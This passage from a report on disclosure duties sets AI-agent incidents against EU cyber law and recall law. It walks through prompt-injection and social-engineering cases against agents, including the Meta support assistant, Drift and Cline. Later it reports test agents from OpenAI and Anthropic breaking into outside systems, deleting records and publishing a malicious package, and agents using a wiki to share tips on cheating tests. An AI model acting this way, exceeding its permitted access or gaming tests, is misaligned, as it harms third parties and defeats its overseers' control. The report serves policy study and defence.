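The manufacturer files the report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform opened on the day the duty began. Manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before that date.

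The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms do not face fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. The duty also covers products that were on the market before the Act, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports.

Authorities usually won't publish these reports, according to Werry and colleagues, and the reporting duty does not itself require anyone to fix the flaw. ENISA has to produce a trend report every two years, with the first due by September 2028, so outsiders may not learn much from the system before then.

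### Which agents the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software supplied on the EU market, together with the remote processing it depends on. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, whether software is covered depends largely on where it runs. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance as excluding software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user". Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the guidance, an installed phone app or browser extension is a product, but a web application that people reach only through a browser generally isn't.

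A coding agent that engineers install on their laptops is therefore covered. Its servers are also covered if the manufacturer designed their software or had it designed, and if the agent would lose at least one of its functions without them. If an agent sends each step back to its developer's servers for planning, those servers would meet both conditions.

Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies if Ana books through the travel company's downloaded app, but not if she gives the same request to the same agent on the company's website. The poisoned hotel page would do identical damage either way. The regulation's stated reason for the distinction is that NIS2 already governs cloud services. But NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and larger providers, and only to significant incidents, so a hijacked agent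 on a small company's website could fall outside both laws.

The reporting duty falls on the manufacturer, defined as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), explains that the Act's obligations apply to manufacturers and not to the operation of the product. The Act is a product law, and a manufacturer can fix a design for everyone who bought it. A bank that runs a purchased coding agent is only a deployer, so Article 14 doesn't require it to report an attack or share its logs with the manufacturer, even if those logs hold the only evidence.

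Deployers can become manufacturers without intending to. If the travel company's name is on the app, the company is the app's manufacturer, even if someone else wrote the agent inside it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that someone who substantially modifies a product also becomes its manufacturer. Giving a purchased agent access to email and then supplying it to customers might count as a substantial modification, since the guidance mentions altered data flows and new external interfaces as possible signs of one.

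The draft guidance includes an example close to Ana's case, a bank's app with a customer support chat that another firm wrote and runs as a standard service. The bank must treat the chat like a third-party component and manage the risk, even though the chat isn't part of the bank's own remote processing. Under the final guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a component if attackers exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. By analogy, the travel company would have to report an attack on the hosted agent inside its app. The developer might have no duty under Article 14 because it supplied a service, although it is the company most likely to notice the same attack on several customers.

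### When a prompt injection is an "actively exploited vulnerability"

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's readiness to follow instructions in a web page fits this definition. A vulnerability becomes actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Ana let the agent into her mailbox but gave the attacker no permission to use it, so her case meets this test once an engineer finds the poisoned page and the outgoing passport scans in the log.

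A researcher who tries the same page on a test account does not trigger the duty, because a recital exempts good-faith testing. Publishing a working attack does not trigger it either. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gave this example in a September webinar, explaining that a flaw isn't actively exploited if nobody has observed an attacker using the exploit. For that reason, the 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot would not have triggered the duty. The manufacturer must also be aware of the attack with reasonable certainty, the same test as in breach law, so poor logs can delay this duty too.

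What counts as one vulnerability is less clear. The flaw could be defined as the language model's general inability to separate instructions from data, which developers knew was being attacked long before September 2026. A developer that had already seen such attacks on its own product could then argue that it has nothing new to report, however many hotel pages criminals poison.

The better reading is that each specific route is a separate vulnerability, such as an agent emailing an attachment to an unfamiliar address without asking the user. Article 14 requires details of the corrective measure, which makes most sense for a fault specific enough to correct. But two poisoned pages that use different wording to reach the same mail tool should probably count as one vulnerability. Otherwise a manufacturer would have to file a report for every paraphrase. The Commission has said that it may issue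 further guidance on how the Act relates to the AI Act, and that guidance could usefully cover what counts as a single vulnerability.

The law treats other routes into an agent differently. Stealing a key from a careless employee doesn't exploit a flaw in the product, but stealing one that the product stored badly would. If an attacker inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel, the manufacturer must report a severe incident, even without evidence that anyone's mailbox has leaked.

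### What users must hear under Article 14(8)

Article 14(8) is the part of the Act that could help Ana directly. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also tell them what they can do to reduce the impact. For the travel app, that could mean telling Ana to delete an unfamiliar forwarding rule, look through her sent mail and ask her bank about the deposit. Unlike a breach notice, this notice does not depend on whether personal data was involved, so the manufacturer would have to send it even if the attacker had only taken money.

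The notice to users has no fixed deadline or format, unlike the reports to authorities. The Commission's draft guidance allows manufacturers to give detailed information only to the customers concerned, particularly where publication could help other attackers. A recital suggests a notice on the company's website, or direct contact where the company can reach users and the risk justifies it. If a manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT that received its report may inform the users itself.

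The weak point in Article 14(8) is the word "users", because the Act defines a consumer but not a user. Ana is plainly a user of the app. Her sister and her colleagues aren't, so the travel company has no duty to notify them under Article 14(8), even though the malicious link is in the colleagues' inboxes. If the product is an agent that a bank installs, the manufacturer could probably meet its duty by telling the bank, and the Act wouldn't then require the bank to tell its customers.

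### Triggers, deadlines and wording in recall law

Recall laws are mostly triggered by a risk of physical injury, but they are more specific than disclosure practice about what a company must say and offer. The table describes three of these laws.

| Law | Trigger | Report to the authority | Notice to owners | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, or the vehicle fails a federal standard | Within five working days | By letter, within 60 days of the report | Free repair, replacement, or a refund less depreciation |
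| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Information reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Within 24 hours, after an investigation that should normally take no more than ten working days | Usually negotiated with the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Repair, replacement or refund |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | The manufacturer has reason to believe the product is dangerous | Immediately | Directly to every affected consumer the company can identify | A choice of at least two among repair, replacement and refund, with limited exceptions |

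Under the vehicle law, the five-day reporting period starts when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists, so a company could benefit from delaying that decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can penalise such delays. In 2014 General Motors agreed to pay $35 million for reporting a faulty ignition switch late.

American vehicle makers must head their recall letters to owners "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" and state that they have decided a safety defect exists. They must describe the risk and say what the owner should do, and they must not imply that the defect may not exist or that the owner's car doesn't have it. If no remedy is ready, they must still notify owners, then write again when the remedy is available.

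The EU regulation, which has applied since December 2024, goes further by requiring recall notices to carry the headline "Product safety recall" and avoid anything that may reduce consumers' perception of the risk. The regulation gives examples of what to leave out: "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary", "in rare situations", and statements that nobody has reported an accident.

Notices about hacked systems often use similar phrases, saying that the company is acting "out of an abundance of caution" or has "no evidence" that anyone misused the data. A company whose agent kept no usable log can truthfully say it has no evidence, but a reader is likely to be reassured and might not look for the forwarding rule. An equivalent ban for agents would need to cover reassurance based on missing evidence, while still letting a company report that it had examined complete records and found nothing.

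None of these laws clearly requires a recall of Ana's agent. The agent took money and documents but didn't threaten her health, and the American consumer statute covers "articles", a word that fits physical goods such as heaters better than hosted services. These laws would matter more for an agent that controlled a physical product.

### Waymo's recall and Cruise's missing facts

Driverless cars show how recall law works when the manufacturer can repair every unit remotely. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars because its software could let them pass stopped school buses. Waymo had already sent the cars new software in November, so none had to visit a garage.

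The law treats a safety defect as a recall matter even after the repair, so Waymo had to publicly describe the defect and its remedy. A software vendor in the same position might have published nothing. A public filing gives outsiders a specific claim to test, though it doesn't show that the fix works. In Waymo's case, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded further illegal passes after the update.

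The notice to owners was much less useful, because Waymo owns and runs the cars and would be sending the letter to itself. Passengers, and parents whose children had been getting off a bus, had no right to a letter. Hosted agents raise the same problem, because the company that operates the product is often its only "owner" and the people at risk are outside the company.

A developer can't repair a defect remotely until it has a fix. American vehicle makers must notify owners of a defect even when no remedy is ready. A recall of an agent with an unfixed injection flaw could likewise start with a warning or a restriction, long before the developer had new software.

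On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

Cruise also met with regulators and played them video of the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff had expected regulators to understand the crash from the video alone, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

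Losing permission to operate was probably a heavier sanction for Cruise than the financial penalties, which came later and were modest for a company of its size. The state's utilities commission imposed a $112,500 penalty, and Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million in September 2024. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

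The missing fact matters for agents because it concerned what the car did after the first impact. Cruise could blame a human driver for that impact, but its own car dragged the pedestrian. A travel company could likewise report accurately that an outsider planted instructions on a hotel page, but leave out that its agent then spent ten minutes searching mailboxes and writing to people's colleagues. If companies had to report only the cause of an incident, their reports would omit most of the harm to Ana. Reports need to cover the agent's actions up to the point when someone stopped it.

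### What recalling an agent would mean

The EU AI Act's definition of a recall already includes disabling an AI system or taking it out of service, as well as returning it to its provider. The corresponding duty to act applies to high-risk systems, which a hotel-booking agent would not normally be. The Cyber Resilience Act is a closer match. Once it applies in full, authorities will be able to order the recall or withdrawal of a product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk. Its definition of such a risk includes considerable material loss, so stolen money could count. In exceptional cases the Commission could act itself, for instance if attackers were exploiting known flaws in a widely sold product and its manufacturer offered no patch.

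Those powers deal with the product, but to put things right for Ana, a recall would also have to deal with what the product had done, starting with **suspension**. The developer can suspend a hosted agent quickly, but a complete shutdown may strand customers whose trips are half booked. Disabling the mail tool while leaving hotel searches running would cause less trouble if the developer knows which tool the attacker used. If it doesn't, stopping everything is safer.

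**Revoking credentials** comes next, because an attacker who has copied a token can keep using it while the agent is off. But if the travel company gives up its access to Ana's mailbox immediately, it can no longer remove the forwarding rule, which is part of her mail provider's settings and will keep working. Ana may have to delete the rule herself or agree to let a person at the company do it, which she might reasonably refuse after what happened.

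Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. An attacker's planted instructions can be saved there and take effect weeks later, when nothing on the web looks suspicious. A recall would need to remove them from the memory of every affected customer's agent, along with any false facts the attacker had added, such as a fraudulent payment address saved as a favourite hotel's. Wiping the whole memory is simpler but deletes legitimate preferences. It may also destroy the evidence of who was affected, so the company should save a protected copy first.

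**Reversing the agent's actions** has no good precedent in recalls of heaters or cars. The company can cancel a pending booking on its own, but recovering the deposit requires the bank's help. The deleted confirmation may still be in the mail provider's trash. A follow-up message to Ana's colleagues works only if it arrives before they open the link, and nobody can undo the attacker's having seen a passport scan. When an action can't be reversed, the remedy is to warn the people affected promptly and help them with the consequences.

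A recall refund would cover at most the price of the product, and Ana may have paid nothing for the agent. **Compensation** for wider harm comes from other law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products marketed after that date, treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud. It covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not purely financial loss. Ana might use it to recover the cost of restoring her deleted mail, but to get the deposit back she would need her bank, her contract with the travel company or another legal claim. Her sister, who has to pay for a new passport, bought nothing that the company could refund.

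## Case reports of deployed agents exploited by outsiders

The laws on breaches, software flaws and recalls leave companies much choice about what to tell people. Three attacks in 2025 and 2026 have enough of a public record to show what companies chose. Outsiders talked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. Attackers stole the access keys of Drift, a sales chat agent that hundreds of companies used. The third attack apparently began with an AI bot that sorted bug reports for the coding tool Cline, and it ended with a tampered release on developers' computers.

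### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI assistant for account problems. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta advertised that the assistant could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets. Because the assistant could recover an account itself, not just explain how to do it, anyone who persuaded it could take over the account.

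The attackers deceptively asked the assistant to use their own email address for someone else's account. They then received a password reset link at that address, set a new password and locked the owner out. Some wanted short usernames, which collectors buy for large sums. Others posted political messages from well-known accounts.

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta denied that the assistant was at fault and said it "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta attributed the failure to a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account.

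Meta's explanation is technically plausible. People can persuade a language model to do things it shouldn't, so ordinary code behind it should check identity. But Meta had connected the assistant to that code and let it send reset links, and people who lost their accounts have little reason to care which part failed. The distinction matters more to other companies with similar assistants. If they heard only Meta's version, they might test the code and neglect the agent, while headlines blaming the chatbot could lead them to neglect the code.

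The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* reported that Meta objected to the term "data breach" because nobody had broken into its own systems. Meta still filed a notice in Maine's public register of data breaches.

### The start date and the announced fix

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Some people may have known the method earlier. The Decoder cited a security blog that had traced the first mention of it on Telegram, a messaging service, to late March, soon after the assistant launched.

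Meta may have discovered the problem before its official discovery date. The Decoder, which relied partly on the same blog, reported that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before that date. Legal deadlines run from discovery, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company to say when that was. In this case, the two-day difference wouldn't have made Meta late under Maine's 30-day rule.

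Meta's letter to Nebraska doesn't explain how the company found out about the takeovers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May. After instructions circulated there, hackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official that same weekend. The publicity may well have alerted Meta, which would mean that six weeks of quieter takeovers had not alerted it.

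On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said, "This issue has been resolved and we are securing impacted accounts", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. On Tuesday, more users reported losing access, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

After Meta's announcement, Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for reverse-engineering apps, reported that someone had hijacked her secondary account and changed the password on her main one. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* also relayed claims that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the route behind it open.

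Nobody has confirmed the story about the button, and people who sell stolen accounts have an interest in saying that their method still works. Some of the Tuesday lockouts could have come from earlier takeovers or from Meta's own security measures, which required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity again. Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the exploitation.

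Even so, the word "resolved" was risky that Monday. It gave users who read it less reason to check their accounts while Meta, by its own description, was still securing some of them. Meta could have said just as quickly that it had closed one route and was still looking for affected accounts.

### What Meta told users and regulators

Users first heard from Meta through password reset emails and security warnings. The Next Web quotes a warning that Instagram had "detected some suspicious activity", followed by instructions to reset the password. The warning covered the most urgent step, but a person who read only those words could easily have blamed their own weak password rather than a fault at Meta.

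Wong complained that Meta told users nothing directly until the press had the story, according to a guide from the consumer site All About Cookies, *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. In the first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, people who had lost accounts described having no way to reach a human about the problem.

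Meta wrote to state attorneys general on Friday 5 June, five days after the discovery. The next day, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* published the first count of people affected, 20,225, taken from the notice in Maine. Stone had earlier declined to give a number.

At that point Meta had not yet sent formal notices to users. It promised Nebraska it would send them "as soon as practical", with advice to review security settings and turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Maine's listing dates the consumer notice to 19 June. Meta sent it electronically and offered no identity theft protection.

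An electronic notice is quick and cheap, but after an account takeover the contact details on the account may be the attacker's. Meta would have needed to send the notice to the address on file before the attack.

The Nebraska letter describes the bug and the repairs in reasonable detail. It lists what an intruder could have seen, including contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and linked accounts, but states that Meta doesn't know what anyone looked at. It omits the date the misuse began, which an account owner would need to identify the posts and messages an intruder could have written. That date is public only because Maine's form has a field for it.

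In Meta's entry on the same form, the field for the information acquired is blank and the type of breach is "Other".

Both documents cover what attackers could read but not what they did with the accounts, which was the purpose of many of the takeovers. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. For a small business that trades under its Instagram name, this could easily be the worst part of the incident. The Nebraska letter also leaves out the people who had exchanged private messages with the hijacked accounts. An intruder could have read their messages or written to them posing as a friend, but Meta promised to notify only the account holders.

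Meta told Nebraska it had disabled the support tool, but in the internal documents, employees wrote that they had agreed "to leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. These statements can both be true if the experiment was the faulty way into the tool, but the attorney general would probably have understood Meta to mean a broader shutdown.

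Meta had a reason to keep its other assistants running. It told Isaac and Tan that, in the previous year, its support agents had helped raise by 30% the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts. A full shutdown could have made some victims of this attack wait longer to regain access to their accounts.

### How many accounts

Isaac and Tan report that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that attackers breached 20,000 of them. The second number is close to the figure of 20,225 from Maine. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. The other 14,000 or so presumably did not meet all three conditions, for instance because a second login step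 kept the attacker out.

Meta calls its figure an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool to reset their own passwords. That is a fair caution, but the figure could also be too low. Wong reported losing an account that had two-factor authentication. That may have been a different attack, since the hackers said their method failed against accounts with a second login step, according to Krebs on Security, and they had no motive to understate what it could do. But Meta's method excludes all accounts with two-factor authentication, so its figure can't be an upper bound on how many of those were taken.

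It's also unclear whether the 20,225 people were all American. Meta reported 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. If all 20,225 had lived in the United States and been spread evenly by population, Maine would have had about 80 and Nebraska about 120. This is only a rough check, because the attackers chose accounts for their names and fame, but it suggests that many of the victims lived abroad. If any lived in the EU, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying regulators would have applied. European regulators don't routinely publish the reports they receive, so the American filings remain the best public evidence of what may have been a worldwide incident.

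Even the most famous case is disputed. Meta confirmed that someone hacked the Obama White House account but denied that the hacker used this method.

### Drift and the companies connected to it

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers for a company's sales team. Its vendor, Salesloft, connects it to other services, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For those connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. The companies that deployed Drift depended on Salesloft to keep their tokens safe.

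In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens and used them directly, so they did not need to deceive the chat agent. A Google analyst told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported customer records in bulk, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other systems. Salesloft later found that the attackers had been in its code repositories as early as March, months before the thefts began.

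*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes logs from two victims. At one company, someone logged in through Drift on 17 August from an unfamiliar address while the account's user was active elsewhere. At the other, a day later, the attacker logged in, ran queries and sent a deletion request within a minute. Software from Foulger's employer, the security company Darktrace, suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's approval. Darktrace sells that software and chose the example, but it's still hard to see how anyone could have approved the step in time.

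Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers had deleted their query jobs but left the logs intact, so customers could still look for evidence of what had been taken.

### An account of the scope that changed in three days

Salesloft sent customers its first alert, about Drift's connection to Salesforce, on 19 August, 11 days after the thefts began. The next day Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for that connection, and the attacks on Salesforce data stopped.

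On Monday 25 August, Salesloft announced that it had notified all affected customers and that the attack was limited to those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google published its advisory on Tuesday, and one of its analysts said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The same day, Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both descriptions could be accurate, since Salesforce has a very large customer base, but they would have given a worried customer quite different impressions.

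Google corrected the reported scope of the breach on Thursday. The attackers had also stolen tokens for other connections, and on 9 August they had used some to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the platform as compromised.

For three days, customers that used Drift without Salesforce had Salesloft's assurance that they were safe. Google revoked the email tokens only after this finding, more than a week after the Salesforce tokens were revoked and nearly three weeks after the attackers first used the email tokens. Larsen and colleagues note that Salesloft based its assurance on the data available at the time, and there is no evidence of bad faith. But Salesloft could have told those customers that it hadn't yet ruled out other connections, and they might then have replaced their tokens on Monday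 as a precaution.

The companies were much firmer about what was not at fault. Salesforce stressed that its core platform had no vulnerability and Google that nobody had compromised Workspace itself, much as Meta had defended its assistant. Such statements help engineers decide what to repair, but they are less useful to people whose details were in the stolen records.

That person was several steps removed from the first notices. Salesloft, Salesforce and Google notified organisations, which then had to work out what the attackers had taken and whose data it was. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their logs and open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the attackers had run. A deployer might therefore have to wait for the platform's evidence before deciding whom to notify under breach law. Google referred questions about the impact to "Salesloft or its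 customers".

The stolen records included support cases, where people tend to write whatever they think will get a problem solved. Many of those people had probably never heard of Drift. The figure of 700 refers to organisations. Nobody has published a total for the people in their records, and there is no good measure of what happened to them afterwards. When CyberScoop asked in late August, Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials further, but the thefts had ended barely a week earlier.

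### Cline and the unanswered warning

Cline is an AI coding agent that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025, the company behind it set up an AI bot to sort bug reports on its public project page. The bot could run commands, and anyone could file a report containing instructions for it. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use such instructions, through several further steps, to obtain the keys Cline uses to publish new versions of its software.

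Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and, by Khan's account, followed up several times without an answer. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the report. Cline removed the bot the same day. Cline also tried to cancel the exposed publishing keys, but cancelled the wrong one and left a working key in place.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen key to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. Developers who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that they hadn't asked for. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours. OpenClaw is ordinary open-source software, so the damage was probably slight, but the attacker could have used the same key to distribute something much worse.

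After getting no answer in January, Khan published, having waited a little less than CERT/CC's usual 45 days and far less than the 90 that Project Zero allows. Publication got the bot removed within hours, after weeks of private messages had apparently achieved nothing. It may also have drawn an attacker's attention to Cline while a working key was still exposed. The order of events doesn't show which effect was larger.

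Cline told the public which version was affected and advised developers to update and to remove OpenClaw. It couldn't write to each of them because publishers can't see who has downloaded the tool from the registry. A public advisory works fairly well here, since developers can check their version number to find out whether they were affected. Owners of Instagram accounts and people whose data was in Salesforce records had nothing similar to check.

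Researchers counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered version. This count doesn't show how many people were affected, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day and one developer may have installed it on two laptops.

### Where the time went

The table counts days from the earliest reported misuse of accounts, data or software, leaving aside the attackers' earlier access to Salesloft and Cline.

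| | Meta | Drift | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest reported misuse | 17 April 2026 | 8 August 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Discovery or first alert | Discovery after 44 days | First alert after 11 days | Release withdrawn after about 8 hours, 47 days after Khan's private warning |
| First word to those affected | Password reset messages, after about 45 days | Alert to customers, after 11 days | Public advisory, the same day |
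| Later notices | State officials after 49 days, formal notice to users after 63 | Wider scope announced after 20 days | No direct notice possible |
| Main contents | The bug, the data within reach, the repairs, security advice | Affected connections, signs to look for in logs, keys to replace | Affected version, how to update, what to remove |
| Main gaps | Start date missing from the Nebraska letter, changed usernames, people who had exchanged messages with the accounts | At first, every connection except Salesforce | Number of machines affected |
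| Published count | 20,225 people, as an upper bound | More than 700 organisations, potentially | About 4,000 downloads |

Meta's formal notice reached users 63 days after the first takeovers. Meta says it knew nothing for the first 44 of those days, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the remaining 19. In the Drift case, the first customer alert came after 11 days, when the attackers had finished most of their work. Cline responded quickly once the tampered release appeared, but it had missed its best chance to protect users weeks earlier. In each case, noticing the attack or reading the warning sooner would have protected more people than notifying them faster.

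Three cases can't establish how long such delays usually last, particularly since each became public for its own reasons. Hackers bragged about the Instagram takeovers and posted from famous accounts. Google analysts were following the Drift attackers, and Khan was already watching Cline. A company that caught an attack within an hour and phoned its six affected customers might never appear in the news, and leaving out such companies makes deployers as a group look slower than they are. Companies that never discovered an attack are also missing, which has the opposite effect.

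The kind of harm also affects which incidents become public. An Instagram user who can't log in knows immediately that something is wrong and has good reason to complain publicly. Ana can still log in to her mailbox and her trip to Lisbon is booked, so there may be no complaint for a journalist or regulator to follow up.

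## Case reports of agents that entered outside systems with no attacker, and the AI incident laws

In 2026 several organisations discovered that agents they were testing had broken into other companies' systems or filled strangers' websites with messages. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tests and went much further than the testers intended. No outsider had hijacked them. Unlike Ana, who chose the travel company's agent, the victims had no tie to the operator, meaning whoever was running the agent. Some victims noticed nothing, and others saw an intrusion but couldn't tell whose agent was behind it, so often only the operator could tell them.

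Breach law does little for these victims because it puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, not the one whose agent took it. The operators mostly decided for themselves what to disclose, and their decisions varied a good deal.

### Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took credentials, private code and some internal data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it promised to contact affected customers directly. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

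Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and was confident that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model the agent used. It suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable one that had none. In both cases, it wrongly assumed that a hostile person was behind the agent.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report dates the alert that led to the discovery to Sunday 19 July. On Monday, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and concluded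 that they were probably looking at the same incident. On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

Hugging Face therefore learned the cause nine days after the intrusion began, but only one day after the alert at OpenAI. As with Meta and Drift, most of the delay came before anyone at the responsible company understood what was happening. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner on the basis of some earlier signals.

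Hugging Face had closed the entry point, rebuilt the compromised machines and contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. A smaller company might not have managed any of this. But even Hugging Face couldn't determine on its own whose agents had entered its systems, or whether a criminal now had its credentials.

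In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during separate tests. OpenAI was notifying the owners of those services, but accounts normally belong to a service's customers, who would depend on the service to pass on the warning. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies one of the affected parties as a customer of the cloud company Modal.

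At first Hugging Face, the victim, published much more than OpenAI, the operator. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI later published a longer technical report, so the contrast was partly due to timing.

### Anthropic's search of old test records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach on Monday 27 July and told the public on Thursday 30 July.

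The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. In the most serious case, the agent got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Without the search, these organisations might never have found out, and a deadline for notifying them would not have helped.

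Anthropic didn't name the organisations, which protects any that still have weaknesses to repair. But the one organisation Anthropic hadn't reached could hardly have recognised itself from an anonymous description.

In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 outside systems before the registry took it down. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic notified the security company and gave the registry the technical details. The July post doesn't mention any contact with the owners of the other 14 systems, whom Anthropic may have had no way to identify.

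On September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for its first search, which overlooked a set of relevant records. The company found the incident in August while preparing material for outside investigators, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. It had notified all the affected parties by the time it published, but the victims of the January incident had waited more than six months to be told.

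Anthropic also changed its account of the earlier incidents. In July it described the agent's access to the database, and in September it added that the agent had deleted records. A company that hears only about access has little reason to look for missing data, although Anthropic may have told the victims more in private. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model. In September it put more weight on the model's recklessness and regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

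Waiting until September to tell the victims would still have been worse. Anthropic had described its July account as its current understanding and promised corrections. Salesloft did neither when it assured some Drift customers that they were safe.

### Incidents that reached the public late

On Friday 4 September, Reuters and the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

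*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The wiki's moderators already knew something was wrong and had begun deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, so the moderators had no confirmation that OpenAI was involved until the company provided it.

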